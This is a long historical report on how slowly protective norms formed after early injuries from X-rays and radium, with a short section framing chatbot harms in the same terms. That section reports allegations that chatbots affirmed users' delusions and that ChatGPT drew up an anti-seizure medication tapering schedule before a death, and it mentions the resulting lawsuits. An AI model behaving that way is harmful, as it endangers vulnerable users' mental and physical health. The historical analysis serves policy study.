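# How long protective norms took to form after early injuries from new technologies, and what that predicts for conversational AI

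## What is being timed: first injuries, warnings and protective norms

New technologies, including X-rays, radium and asbestos, have often injured people for years before anyone agreed on safety rules. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of hazard histories, takes its starting date from radiation injuries reported in 1896. It dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, a hundred years before Britain banned the material. Users of conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, and their families, now allege injuries while the rules are still forming. How long did protection take in earlier cases, what made the wait longer or shorter, and how much of that applies to chatbots?

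A single number for each technology can hide what was timed. In medicine, research supposedly takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced that figure to three studies that had measured different things. One measured the time from original research to use in practice by adding up other people's estimates for separate phases. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. Another study followed citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care. The third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and 17 years was the upper end of its range. Morris and colleagues suspect that the studies may agree partly because citation indexes and memories don't go back far enough to capture the longest lags.

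Figures for hazards have the same problem. According to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, New Zealand took more than two decades to get rid of leaded petrol. The count is 14 years if it runs from the first American regulatory moves in 1972 to the start of New Zealand's own phase-down in 1986, and eight if it runs from the publication of key local research on children in 1988 to the final phase-out in 1996. The eight-year count starts two years after the country had begun to act.

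The intervals for PCBs, industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment, vary even more widely. Sweden banned PCBs in 1972, six years after the chemist Sören Jensen reported finding them in the environment. The interval from the workplace evidence of the 1930s to the bans of the 1970s and 1980s is almost half a century. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) cites United Nations figures of 55 to 58 years from first scientific publication to global action on PCBs, DDT and mercury. These figures can all be right because they measure the time between different events.

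### Where the clock starts

The *first documented injury* is the earliest harm to a person that somebody wrote down at the time and attributed to the technology, even tentatively, as when a doctor suspected a link. Harm to laboratory animals does not count, and neither does a case that a historian diagnosed decades later, because nobody could have acted on that diagnosis when the injury happened.

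An injury can be documented without being made public. Makers of PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals", found evidence of harm to people and animals in the late 1960s and early 1970s and did not share it. Hocherman and colleagues borrow the term "unseen science" for such knowledge. When company files surface late, the date of the first documented injury can move back by many years, so reports can usefully give the date of first publication as well.

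An *early warning* is a credible published statement that a technology may cause harm, whether it comes before or after the first injury. The European Environment Agency asked its contributors for the date of the first credible scientific warning, so its intervals start there rather than at the first injury. The difference hardly matters for asbestos, because the 1898 warning already mentioned damaged lungs. It matters a great deal for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that thin the ozone layer, because the 1974 warning was based on atmospheric chemistry rather than an injured patient. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after that warning, in 1987, but there is no obvious first documented injury from which to count instead.

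*Attribution* means establishing that the technology caused a given harm. It often comes long after the first suspicion, and it can account for most of the wait for a protective norm or almost none of it. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026) separates the first signal, the identification of the cause and the regulation for several chemicals that harmed wildlife. Asian vultures began dying in huge numbers in the 1990s. Once researchers had tied the deaths to diclofenac, a painkiller that farmers gave to cattle, regulators moved fairly quickly, and India banned its veterinary use in 2006. For tributyltin, a ship paint ingredient that sterilised sea snails, most of the delay came after attribution. Biologists recognised severe effects early and France restricted the paint in 1982, but a worldwide prohibition took until 2003–2008. Faster science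 would therefore have helped the vultures much more than the snails.

### Latency and lag

*Latency* is the time between a person's exposure and the appearance of the resulting harm. It is hours for cholera and about 40 years on average for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. *Lag* is the time from the first documented injury to a named kind of protective rule. Lag depends on institutions, so a parliament can shorten it, but it cannot shorten latency, which is biological. Some writers use the terms differently. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* uses "latency" for the decades of policy delay over PCBs.

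The lag starts when a harm appears, so it excludes the latency before that first injury. A long latency can still lengthen the lag, however. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European collection, describes a "latency lacuna" in which factories have usually become cleaner by the time old exposures produce disease. Employers can then argue that present conditions are safe, and nobody can prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Because of latency, people also keep falling ill from old exposures after a rule has taken hold, so the injury count is a poor guide to when protection began.

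A long lag is not necessarily a failure. Hocherman and colleagues prefer "time lag" to "delay" because "delay" implies that someone missed an expected date. Part of the lag is spent finding out whether the danger is real. A *false alarm* is a warning that led to restrictions and later proved unfounded. A society that regulated at every first warning would have many of them.

### The stages a norm can reach

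A *hazard norm* is a shared rule for limiting a known danger, whether professional advice, company policy, a technical standard or law. Lawyers distinguish hard law, which a state can enforce, from soft law, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) adds that soft law can still create real obligations. Dating when a norm formed requires more than these two categories.

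| Stage | What exists | What dates it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | Practitioners tell one another to take care | Letters, journal notes |
| Professional or company rule | A society or firm adopts a rule for its own members, staff or products | Minutes, handbooks, published policies |
| Measurable standard | A number or test that an outsider could check | The published standard |
| Binding rule | A state can penalise a breach | The date the law takes effect |
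| Enforcement | Inspectors or courts apply the penalty | Inspections, fines, prosecutions |
| Ban or redesign | The product leaves the market, or its makers remove the danger from it | The ban, withdrawal or design change |

A call for rules counts as a warning, not yet a norm. In the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026), for example, psychologists press for safeguards for vulnerable chatbot users, which places the article at the start of the period being timed.

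Cases also don't always move through the table's rows in order. A firm may redesign a product before any legislature has noticed the problem, and a binding rule may contain no number. The measurable standard has its own row because, without a figure or a test, an inspector has almost no way to show that a user ignored advice to be careful. Enforcement has its own row because a law can go unused. Britain's asbestos regulations of 1931 had produced two prosecutions by 1968. Morris and colleagues found a similar gap in medicine, where studies that stop at the publication of a guideline miss the time before doctors follow it. Such studies can also overestimate the delay, because doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before any guideline mentions it.

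The date given for a protective norm depends as much on the place as on the stage being timed. France restricted tributyltin in 1982, some two decades before the worldwide restriction, so that date is wrong for most of the world's harbours.

### One history, several lags

In an invented case, a factory glue goes on sale in 1895. In 1902 a chemist warns in print that its vapour probably damages nerves, and protective norms follow slowly.

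| Year | Event | Years since first documented injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | A doctor describes a worker with numb hands after ten years at the bench, and suspects the glue | 0 |
| 1910 | A medical journal advises working by an open window | 5 |
| 1920 | A survey comparing gluers with other workers settles the cause | 15 |
| 1925 | An engineering society publishes a limit for vapour in the air | 20 |
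| 1940 | A statute makes the limit binding | 35 |
| 1948 | Inspectors bring the first prosecution | 43 |
| 1965 | The government bans the glue | 60 |

The worker's ten years at the bench are latency. The lag is 5 years if it ends with informal advice, 20 if it ends with a measurable standard and 60 if it ends with a ban. It also depends on the starting point. The lag is 5 years from attribution in 1920 to the published limit, which matches the lag to informal advice only by coincidence, and 63 years from the chemist's warning to the ban. A spokesman for the glue makers and a campaigner could therefore quote lags of 5 and 60 years, and both would be accurate.

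The same is true of real cases. Britain introduced its first asbestos dust regulations 33 years after the warning of 1898, revised them after 71 years and banned asbestos after 100.

The rest of this report therefore states the start and end of every lag, as in "20 years from the first documented injury to a measurable standard", and the country where countries differ. If a lag has to start at a warning or at attribution instead of an injury, because the source counted that way or no early injury is on record, the text says so.

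### Cases that have not finished

Someone studying the invented glue in 1930 would have known that advice took 5 years and a standard took 20, but could have recorded the lag to a binding rule only as "at least 25 years". Statisticians call an observation right-censored when, as here, only its minimum is known. A case can be finished at one stage but not the next, and it may never reach a ban, because some hazards do not need one.

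A present-day example is 6PPD-quinone, a chemical that forms when a tyre additive reacts with ozone. Rain washes it off roads into streams, where it kills coho salmon. People had reported the die-offs for decades before researchers found the cause. As Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci note, neither the United States nor the European Union has banned the additive. The interval from first signal to ban is already decades long and still growing.

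Leaving out technologies that don't yet have a protective norm makes norms seem to form faster than they do. Suppose two technologies cause their first documented injuries in the same year, and one gets a binding rule after 5 years and the other after 40. Ten years after those injuries, a researcher who averages only the completed cases would report 5 years. One who treats the open case as if it had closed that day would report 7.5. The true average is 22.5 years, but nobody can know that yet. At that point, a researcher can accurately report only that one rule took 5 years and the other will take at least 10.

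### Conversational AI and the evidence about it

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, hold open-ended conversations. A *companion chatbot* is one designed or adopted for a sustained personal relationship. The alleged injuries are of several kinds. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes delusions that can develop when a chatbot affirms grandiose or paranoid ideas. The press uses the label "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers another suit, over a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine. Some of these injuries will be harder to attribute to a chatbot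 than others, because a medication schedule can leave a text that experts can check against a medical record, while a delusion may have begun before the first conversation.

For the older technologies, the evidence is mostly archival: inspectors' reports, journal articles and statutes. These records date harms well, but only the harms that somebody wrote down. Comparing matched cases can suggest which differences go with a long lag, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats historical comparison as a legitimate basis for AI policy where experiments leave gaps. With only a handful of cases, though, several explanations usually fit equally well. Statistics on many hazards show how widely lags vary if the sample is not skewed, but samples often are. The European Environment Agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real, then looked for false alarms for comparison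 and found none it thought solid enough to include. Its cases can therefore show how slowly governments reacted to sound warnings, but not how often warnings are sound.

Clinical data on chatbot harms describe the patients who reach a doctor. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. That figure helps a clinic decide whom to ask about chatbot use, but it does not give the risk to an ordinary user, which also depends on how many people use chatbots and stay well. Companies have usage records that could help with that count, but they largely choose what to publish.

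Court filings show when an allegation was made, and litigation can force the disclosure of documents. Gee and Greenberg observe that asbestos compensation trials frequently exposed contradictions between what companies said and what they did. But a complaint is one side's account, and the number of complaints can mislead. Eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on a single day in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these suits shared the same counsel and long identical passages. They are therefore much weaker evidence of injury than eight independent reports would be.

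## X-rays: injuries within months, agreed limits after three decades

X-rays make a good first case because many of the people they injured were doctors and physicists, who described the injuries in journals. Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist at Würzburg, discovered the rays in late 1895 while experimenting with high-voltage current in a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. By spring 1896, manufacturers were selling such tubes to doctors, and the injuries had begun. According to *The Rise of Radiation Protection* (Serwer, 1976), a history of the field up to 1935, the first report of injury was probably one that J. Daniel of Vanderbilt University signed on 23 March 1896. Within a few months, it was widely known that time near an X-ray tube could make hair fall out and skin redden or become inflamed. The lags below run from Daniel's report unless stated otherwise.

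### Burns with a disputed cause

Thomas Edison noted eye and skin injuries in 1896 and warned against too much exposure. The American physicist Elihu Thomson held his little finger in the direct beam over several days. Lambert, in *Radiation*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection, calls this one of the more absurd acts of the period, but it was also a deliberate test of cause and effect within a year of the discovery of X-rays. The beam badly damaged the finger, and Thomson told colleagues to hold back, "or there may be cause for regret when too late".

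Most doctors who used X-rays accepted that the tube somehow burned people, but they blamed static electricity. Many had come from electrotherapy, the treatment of patients with electric current, and they had some evidence. They could sometimes see sparks between the tube and the patient's skin. Moving the tube away reduced the burns, and so, apparently, did an earthed sheet of aluminium. X-rays explain these last two observations just as well, since their intensity falls with the square of the distance and aluminium absorbs some of them. Because of this mistake, thin aluminium or tin became the usual shield, and some operators avoided lead because they thought that unearthed lead would gather harmful charge near the skin.

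By 1898 Thomson had tried a second experiment, covering part of a finger with lead that was not earthed and part with an earthed sheet of lighter metal. The result was strong evidence that static electricity was not causing the injuries, but it convinced few people. Serwer explains that clinicians trusted experience with many patients over a laboratory experiment on one finger. Thomson also had a commercial interest, having designed a power source for X-ray tubes that competed with a static-electricity machine whose inventor advertised it as harmless.

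The other popular explanation was individual sensitivity. After newspapers reported burns in 1897 and 1898, practitioners in Germany, Britain and the United States collected cases. They could not establish the cause, but they generally concluded that the burns happened to unusually susceptible people and that the risk to everyone else was small. In 1902 the Boston surgeon E. A. Codman put the injury rate at one case in 5,000, with fewer than half of those serious. But he was counting burns six years after the discovery of X-rays, which was very little help in estimating the risk of cancer.

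In 1899, three years after the first documented injury, the New York journalist John Dennis campaigned for states to license X-ray operators and suggested that injuring a patient was a crime. According to Lambert, many decades passed before anyone acted on his warning.

In 1900 Robert Kienböck, a young doctor in a private clinic in Vienna, traced the burns to the X-rays themselves after an accident. His tube broke while he was treating six patients, and he had to switch to a "softer" one, whose rays penetrated less but were more intense. All six quickly developed skin reactions. The static charge was weaker around the soft tube, so if static had caused the burns, as his opponents believed, they should have become milder. Kienböck then showed that pieces of lead cast protective shadows on the skin, and that the shadows pointed back to the exact spot in the tube where the rays originated. Rubber,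 which blocks electricity, gave no protection. His opponents replied that so many doctors with so many patients could hardly all be wrong, and in 1903 the leading American textbook still recommended an earthed aluminium screen to guard against static.

William Rollins, a Boston dentist, also reached this conclusion. In February 1901 he reported that X-rays had killed guinea pigs inside an earthed metal cage, which would have kept static charge away from them. Codman complained two weeks later that the safe daily use of X-rays in large hospitals deserved "blacker type than the death of two guinea pigs". Rollins went on to publish more than 200 papers by 1904, by Lambert's count. In them he advised doctors to enclose the tube in shielding, narrow the beam and use the smallest exposure that would do. He judged the shielding good enough if a photographic plate left outside it had not fogged after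 seven minutes. Anybody could repeat this test, and it needed no unit of radiation. If a medical society had adopted it, the lag from the first documented injury to a measurable standard might have been under ten years.

Doctors took cancer more seriously than burns. Clarence Dally, Edison's assistant, started working with X-rays in 1896 and by late 1902, about six years later, had a cancer that began in his hands. Surgeons amputated repeatedly, and Dally died in 1904. Doctors reported 54 more cases of X-ray cancer between 1903 and 1911, and 50 of the patients were doctors or technicians.

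### From one doctor's rules to an international committee

Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, who edited Germany's leading X-ray journal, published safety rules in 1903. He wrote that only competent doctors should use X-rays, and that a patient should have less than four minutes of exposure at a distance of 30 centimetres, at most three times a day. Lead should surround the tube and stand between it and the operator. Doctors should also stop judging a tube's penetrating power by holding a hand in the beam and looking at the bones on a fluorescent screen. The immediate reason for the rules was a recent case in which a German court had convicted a doctor of negligent bodily injury and the patient was claiming 36,000 marks. Albers-Schönberg wrote that the rules would protect doctors from such cases as well as the public from burns.

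These rules came seven years after the first documented injury, but they were still informal advice from one respected man. A British journal had already printed looser limits in 1901, and Edison and Thomson had given warnings in 1896. Informal advice therefore took less than a year to appear if general warnings count, and five to seven years if only specific instructions for doctors count.

The first professional rule also has two possible dates. Histories usually start with the German Röntgen Society's guidelines of 1913, as Lambert and the Institute of Medicine's *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* (1996) do. Serwer found that the society had already adopted a set of "theses" in 1910, which obliged members to provide protective equipment, measure doses, carry liability insurance and employ only experienced staff. That makes the lag 14 years rather than 17. The 1913 sheet added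 a numerical standard of at least 2 millimetres of lead, or its equivalent, during long exposures, and authorised workers to refuse to work without adequate protection. The 2-millimetre figure was based on hardly any experiments, but clinics could manage that thickness without much inconvenience. Compliance was voluntary, although a doctor who had followed the sheet would be in a better position in court.

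British guidance followed in 1915, 19 years after the first documented injury. According to Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, its recommendations included enclosing the tubes, testing commercial shields and not using the hand to test the beam. Albers-Schönberg had advised against using the hand 12 years earlier, but some people were evidently still doing it.

X-rays could also damage the tissues that make blood, and by then a few workers had died of leukaemia or severe anaemia. When a physicist raised this at the British Röntgen Society in 1916, one doctor answered that if small exposures added up, long-serving colleagues "would have withered away long since". In March 1921 Ironside Bruce, a leading London radiologist, died of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Newspapers ran alarming stories about rays passing through walls into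 neighbouring rooms. Radiologists were raising public money for a new institute at the time and could not risk such publicity. They formed the British X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, which issued its first report in June, three months after Bruce's death and 25 years after Daniel's report. Its recommendations covered the working hours and leisure of X-ray staff as well as their shielding.

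The first International Congress of Radiology set up a committee on units in 1925. The second, at Stockholm in 1928, set up a committee on protection, which is now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The protection committee could only make recommendations, and in 1928, 32 years after the first documented injury, it did not yet recommend a dose limit.

### Why a limit needed a unit

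The German rule of 1913 specified 2 millimetres of lead, but how much radiation gets through depends on the strength and penetrating power of the beam, and tubes kept improving. In 1919 members of the British Röntgen Society discussed the more penetrating rays from the new Coolidge tubes and could not agree on how much screening an operator needed. To settle this, they had to decide how much radiation could safely reach a person, which required a unit of radiation that was the same in every clinic.

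Doctors had many devices for measuring X-rays, but the results were hard to compare. In 1902 Guido Holzknecht introduced a disc that changed colour under X-rays, with a unit equal to a third of the dose that slightly reddened normal skin. Rival discs and photographic strips followed, but these devices responded differently to soft and hard rays, and French doctors suspected that the units used in Lyons and Paris differed by a factor of four or five. By the early 1920s German clinics had better instruments, which measured the electric charge that X-rays release in air. Many clinics still reported the result as a percentage of whatever dose reddened skin in their own clinic. In 1924 the physicists Leonard Grebe and Heinrich Martius compared 14 clinics and found that this "skin dose" varied by as much as a factor of four. If a limit was written as a fraction of a skin dose, two clinics could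 therefore both have obeyed it while one exposed its staff to four times as much radiation as the other.

In 1928 the Stockholm congress adopted the roentgen, a unit based on the charge X-rays release in air instead of their effect on skin. One roentgen (R) is the exposure that releases one electrostatic unit of charge in 0.00129 grams of air, or about a cubic centimetre. A physicist in any country could reproduce this measurement.

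The lack of a unit explains only part of the delay. A French physicist had used a unit similar to the roentgen by 1908, but clinicians preferred simpler devices. After the First World War, nationalism slowed agreement further. The organisers of radiology conferences in Antwerp in 1920 and London in 1922 excluded the Germans, although Germany led the field in measurement. Once the roentgen existed, the international committee took six more years to set a limit with it.

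### Mutscheller's hundredth and the tolerance dose

In 1925, before the unit was agreed, the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller suggested that a worshould receive no more than one hundredth of a skin-reddening dose in a month. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert proposed a limit of one tenth of such a dose in a year, close to the twelve hundredths a year that Mutscheller's limit allowed.

Mutscheller's monthly limit, a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin, could later be converted to roentgens (R). Meinhold puts the skin-reddening dose at about 600 R, which makes the limit 6 R a month, equivalent to 0.2 R a day or 72 R a year. One roentgen corresponds very roughly to 10 millisieverts, the unit regulators now use for a worker's dose. Mutscheller's limit was therefore around 700 millisieverts a year, about 35 times the present limit of 20.

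In 1934 the international committee adopted 0.2 R a day as its *tolerance dose*, an exposure a person could supposedly receive indefinitely without harm. This was Mutscheller's fraction expressed in the new unit, and it came 38 years after the first documented injury. The American committee chose 0.1 R because its chairman, Lauriston Taylor, wanted a margin for uncertainty. Meinhold dates the lower figure to 1933–34, while the Institute of Medicine dates it to 1936.

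Serwer's account of the years before the First World War suggests why the limit was so high by modern standards. Radiologists knew about X-ray cancers but thought that they grew out of chronic skin damage, so that preventing the damage would prevent nearly all of them. They attributed each new case to the careless practices of the early years. As with asbestos, latency made this belief difficult to disprove. Lambert suggests instead that nobody at the time realised cancer would follow after a long latency, but this is less plausible because dozens of X-ray cancers were on record by 1911. Experts did not give up the idea of a harmless dose until a meeting in Canada in 1949, where they concluded that any exposure might carry some risk.

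None of these limits was law. In the United Kingdom the first binding rules for radiation work were the Ionising Radiations Regulations of 1961.

| Norm | Place | Year | Years since first documented injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albers-Schönberg's rules (informal advice) | Germany | 1903 | 7 |
| Society's theses (professional rule) | Germany | 1910 | 14 |
| 2 mm of lead (measurable standard for shielding) | Germany | 1913 | 17 |
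| Society's guidance (professional rule) | Britain | 1915 | 19 |
| Protection committee's first report (professional rule) | Britain | 1921 | 25 |
| Protection committee and roentgen (no limit yet) | International | 1928 | 32 |
| Tolerance dose (measurable standard for exposure) | International | 1934 | 38 |
| Regulations for workers (binding rule) | United Kingdom | 1961 | 65 |
| Regulations for patients (binding rule) | United Kingdom | 1988 | 92 |

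The time it took to establish that X-rays caused the injuries explains little of the delay. Counting from Kienböck's experiments in 1900 instead of Daniel's report takes four years off each figure, which still leaves 34 years to the tolerance dose and 61 to the British law. The last two figures in the table apply to only one country. The ICRP's timeline lists radiation regulations in several countries as early as the 1920s, while American federal regulators gained the power to set emission standards for X-ray machines only in 1968, 72 years after Daniel's report.

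### Patients and the public

Albers-Schönberg's rules covered patients as well as operators because a patient with a burn could sue. Protection for patients lagged later, when concern shifted to smaller doses whose effects took years to appear. The tolerance dose applied only to workers, and British patients got binding rules 27 years after British workers did. Part of that gap is reasonable, because a fixed limit makes sense for workers, who gain nothing from exposure, whereas a patient may need a large dose. Regulators therefore ask doctors to justify each exposure and keep the dose low, which is harder to enforce than a fixed limit. In 1990 Britain's radiation advisers estimated that a fifth of the country's medical X-rays were clinically unhelpful, and that better methods could cut the total dose to patients by nearly half.

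The shoe-fitting fluoroscope, an X-ray machine that showed children's feet inside their new shoes, served no medical need. According to Lambert, nearly every shoe shop had one in the 1940s and 1950s, and he thinks they only amused children while their parents chose. Some gave off 1 R a minute. At that rate, a child's feet received the international committee's recommended daily limit for a radiation worker in 12 seconds. The comparison is rough because a worker might receive that dose every day, while a child bought shoes a few times a year, but shop assistants used the machines daily. The experts' recommendations had no legal force in shoe shops.

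The delay was longest for unborn children. Klos and Rentetzi (2026), in *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis*, trace the warnings to animal experiments in the first decade of the twentieth century. At a German congress in 1907, the physician Karl Försterling described stunted growth in several species of irradiated mammals, and a foreign guest anxiously asked whether anyone had seen the same in children. By then, Rollins had warned against X-raying pregnant women. Yet in 1924 the Swedish radiologist Lars Edling recommended X-rays for diagnosing pregnancy, based on about 270 examinations.

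In 1956 the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart reported a clear association between X-rays during pregnancy and childhood cancer. Her team had asked the mothers of about a third of the 1,416 children who died of leukaemia and other cancers in Britain over roughly three years whether they had been X-rayed while pregnant. Critics objected that a mother whose child had died might search her memory harder than other mothers. In 1962 Brian MacMahon avoided this problem by using medical records in a study of 734,243 American children, and found the same link with leukaemia. In 1970, however, Seymour Jablon and Hiroo Kato found no such increase in cancer among children whose mothers were pregnant with them when the atomic bombs fell on Japan.

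Klos and Rentetzi regard the dispute over low doses as still open, while Lambert treats the risk from X-rays before birth as accepted. On X-rays in pregnancy, the evidence favours Lambert. MacMahon had removed the main weakness in Stewart's method. According to Lambert, even Richard Doll, whom Klos and Rentetzi name as Stewart's most prominent opponent, estimated in 1989 that these examinations had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in Britain. The ICRP issued its first specific advice on pregnant women in 1965, nine years after Stewart's paper and 69 years after the first documented injury.

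### Did doctors ignore the danger?

Protection against X-rays came early but was uneven, and it depended heavily on the individual doctor. Lambert describes the early doctors' approach as cavalier, and some of the record supports this. Before 1900 many operators used no protection at all, and most thought the sores on their own hands were a minor harm compared with what X-rays could do. But Serwer also found a good deal of caution, much of it misdirected. Some doctors put up an earthed aluminium sheet to protect patients against what they believed was the danger. In treatment they gave short, repeated exposures and stopped when the skin first reddened, which they thought was prudent. In 1905 a visitor to the German Röntgen Society's first congress reported that everyone wore protective gloves, aprons and spectacles. Few operators, however, used the lead-lined cabins that Albers-Schönberg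 recommended, and many avoided the main beam but forgot about the rays that scattered off whatever it hit.

In Serwer's view, radiologists acted together when they feared the courts, the newspapers or the insurers, and otherwise did little, even though they suffered much of the harm themselves. The dates fit this view, since the rules of 1903 followed a lawsuit and the committee of 1921 followed a press scare. An Italian doctor's death offers a rough comparison. In 1914 a prominent British X-ray journal reported that he had died of anaemia after 14 years of X-ray work, much as Bruce would die seven years later, but British radiologists formed no committee. The war may explain some of the difference, and so may the medical evidence, because by 1921 a London physician had described five more cases of severe anaemia, three of them fatal, among people who worked with radium. The causes of the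 1903 rules are just as hard to separate, since the lawsuit, Kienböck's proof and the first cancers all came within about three years. Public pressure clearly affected the timing, but the record cannot show that it would have been enough without the new medical evidence.

Serwer's other comparison is with radium. Marie and Pierre Curie and others who handled it had raw, damaged fingers well before 1903, but there were no lawsuits or newspaper campaigns, and radium protection remained a marginal concern until after the First World War.

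## Radium: dial painters, patent medicines and the 1941 standard

Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of radium in 1898, and within three years it had burned people who handled it. Henri Becquerel, the French physicist who had discovered radioactivity, was burned by a tube of radium he carried in his waistcoat pocket. Pierre Curie deliberately exposed his own arm, and the two men published an account of both injuries in 1901. This report therefore measures lags for radium as a whole from 1901.

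Laboratories learned to take some precautions. At the US National Bureau of Standards, which tested almost all the radium sold in the country, the physicist Noah Dorsey burned his hands and introduced forceps and body shields. In January 1922 federal doctors began an 18-month study of the Bureau's radium staff. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) reports that they placed dental X-ray film on the workers' bodies, found that the forehead received a large dose, and took steps to reduce it. The doctors also suspected damage to the bone marrow, but they did not realise that radium, which is chemically similar to calcium, would settle in the bones of anyone who swallowed it, as hundreds of young women had already been doing at work.

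### How radium got into the painters' bones

The Radium Luminous Materials Corporation of Orange, New Jersey, which became the US Radium Corporation in 1921, made paint from zinc sulphide and a trace of radium. Alpha particles from the radium made the zinc sulphide glow. During the First World War the company employed up to 250 women to paint the dials of watches and military instruments. The numerals were tiny, so the women drew their brushes to a point between their lips. Grace Fryer, who worked there from 1917 to 1920, later said that instructors had told her to do this. She did it about six times per dial and noticed no taste.

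Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician, assumed 14 licks per dial and 250 dials a day, and calculated that a fast worker swallowed 1.75 grams of paint daily. Frederick Flinn, an industrial hygienist at Columbia University whom the company had hired, went to a factory where painters pointed their brushes on cloths. He collected a week's cloths, measured how much paint was on them and arrived at a figure of half a gram a day.

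Argonne National Laboratory's history of its radium research includes the figures needed to work out what that meant. On the lowest estimate of the paint's strength, half a gram held 2.5 micrograms of radium. About 80% of swallowed radium passes straight through the gut, so roughly 0.5 micrograms entered the blood each day. The body excretes most of this too, but stores some in the skeleton. Argonne researchers later measured psychiatric patients whom doctors had injected with known amounts of radium around 1930, and fitted a formula for the fraction R still in the body after t days:

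R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

About 2.5% of the radium remains in the body after a year and 0.5% after 20 years. Many women painted for years, but on these figures eight days of painting would be enough to leave about 0.1 micrograms in the body a year later, the limit American experts eventually adopted.

Alpha particles cannot get through the outer layer of skin, which made the paint seem harmless. Inside bone, they hit living cells directly for as long as the radium stays there. The first symptoms often appeared after a painter had left the job. Fryer's teeth began to fall out about two years after she went to work in a bank.

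### From jaw disease to radioactive breath

Mollie Maggia, a painter at the Orange plant, died on 12 September 1922. Her dentist had already removed her decayed jawbone, but the recorded cause of death was syphilis. The next month an Orange physician reported a similar jaw disease in a former painter and blamed phosphorus, which was long known to destroy match workers' jaws. New Jersey workers could claim compensation for phosphorus poisoning, so health officials inspected the plant. They found no phosphorus and therefore no breach of the law. The physician had named the wrong ingredient but connected the disease to the job, and his report is the first documented case of injury from dial painting.

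The correct explanation came three months later, in a letter of 30 January 1923 that Sharpe quotes in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*. Martin Szamatolski, a state chemist, wrote that he believed radium had caused the jaw disease, a claim Sharpe calls unsupported but accurate. Seven dial painters died between 1922 and 1924, and doctors recorded causes that included mouth ulcers, anaemia and syphilis. Nobody performed an autopsy at the time, partly because the health department had already passed the plant as safe. Local dentists called the disease "jaw rot", and many refused to pull dial painters' teeth for fear of starting it.

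In September 1924 the New York dentist Theodor Blum reported an unusual jaw infection in a dial painter. He was unsure of the cause and put the phrase "radium jaw" in a footnote. Hoffman presented stronger evidence to the American Medical Association in May 1925, describing five dead and twelve living patients. A cluster of that size suggested a workplace cause but could not show which substance was responsible.

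Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, supplied the missing evidence that summer. On 5 June 1925 Edwin Leman, US Radium's chemist, died of aplastic anaemia, and Martland found radium in several of his organs. Martland then examined Sarah Maillefer, a dying painter, with help from Sabin von Sochocky, the paint's probable inventor, who had lost control of the company in 1921.

Martland and von Sochocky used an electroscope, a box containing a charged strip of gold leaf that stands away from its support. Radiation makes the air in the box conduct electricity, so the charge leaks away and the leaf drifts back, faster when the radiation is stronger. They first held the instrument 18 inches above Maillefer's chest to detect gamma rays, which can pass through the body. They then tested her breath, because radium decays into radon, a gas that the blood carries to the lungs. When she died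 a few days later, Martland burned samples of her bone and measured the ash. During this work von Sochocky discovered that his own breath was more radioactive than the painters'. He died of aplastic anaemia in 1928.

Martland's paper, published in December 1925, established that the painters had radium in their bodies and that it was making them ill, but it was partly wrong about how. Martland thought the jaw decayed because specks of paint lodged in the gums and encouraged bacteria, and he listed the spleen, marrow and liver among the main places where radium collected. When Martland presented the work in October, Flinn objected that his own tests had found radium chiefly in the mineral part of bone. Flinn was right about that, but in 1926 he concluded in print that dial painting posed no industrial hazard. He changed his mind after a Connecticut painter broke her thigh bone without falling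 and died in 1927, and by 1928 he had accepted that radium was to blame.

Later evidence confirmed this. In October 1927 doctors exhumed Maggia's body and found 48.4 micrograms of radium, 99% of it in the skeleton. Martland also began to see bone cancers, and by 1931 he had counted five among 18 deaths at the Orange plant, far too many for a rare disease.

### What the company knew

US Radium's chemists had better equipment and more knowledge than its painters, but the company does not seem to have protected the chemists well either, although popular accounts often say it did. In *Radium girls*, Kovarik and Neuzil (1996) write that the chemists typically used lead screens, masks and tongs, and they quote Fryer's lawyer, who said that the company had done nothing to screen or warn the painters. They also write that Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, visited the plant and found the chemist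 Leman handling radium carelessly, with lesions on his hands. Leman scoffed at the danger, and Drinker thought this attitude typical of the plant's managers. Four of the 18 deaths that Martland listed were of male chemists.

The company knew that radium could injure people. One of its publications for hospitals and doctors had a section on radium's dangers, with references going back to 1906. It is less clear whether the company knew early on that swallowing traces of radium could kill. The American Medical Association had accepted radium medicines for internal use in 1914, and Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the company, had swallowed radium himself to see how quickly it would leave his body. Managers could plausibly have believed in 1920 that the paint was harmless, but this was no longer a reasonable excuse after the summer of 1924.

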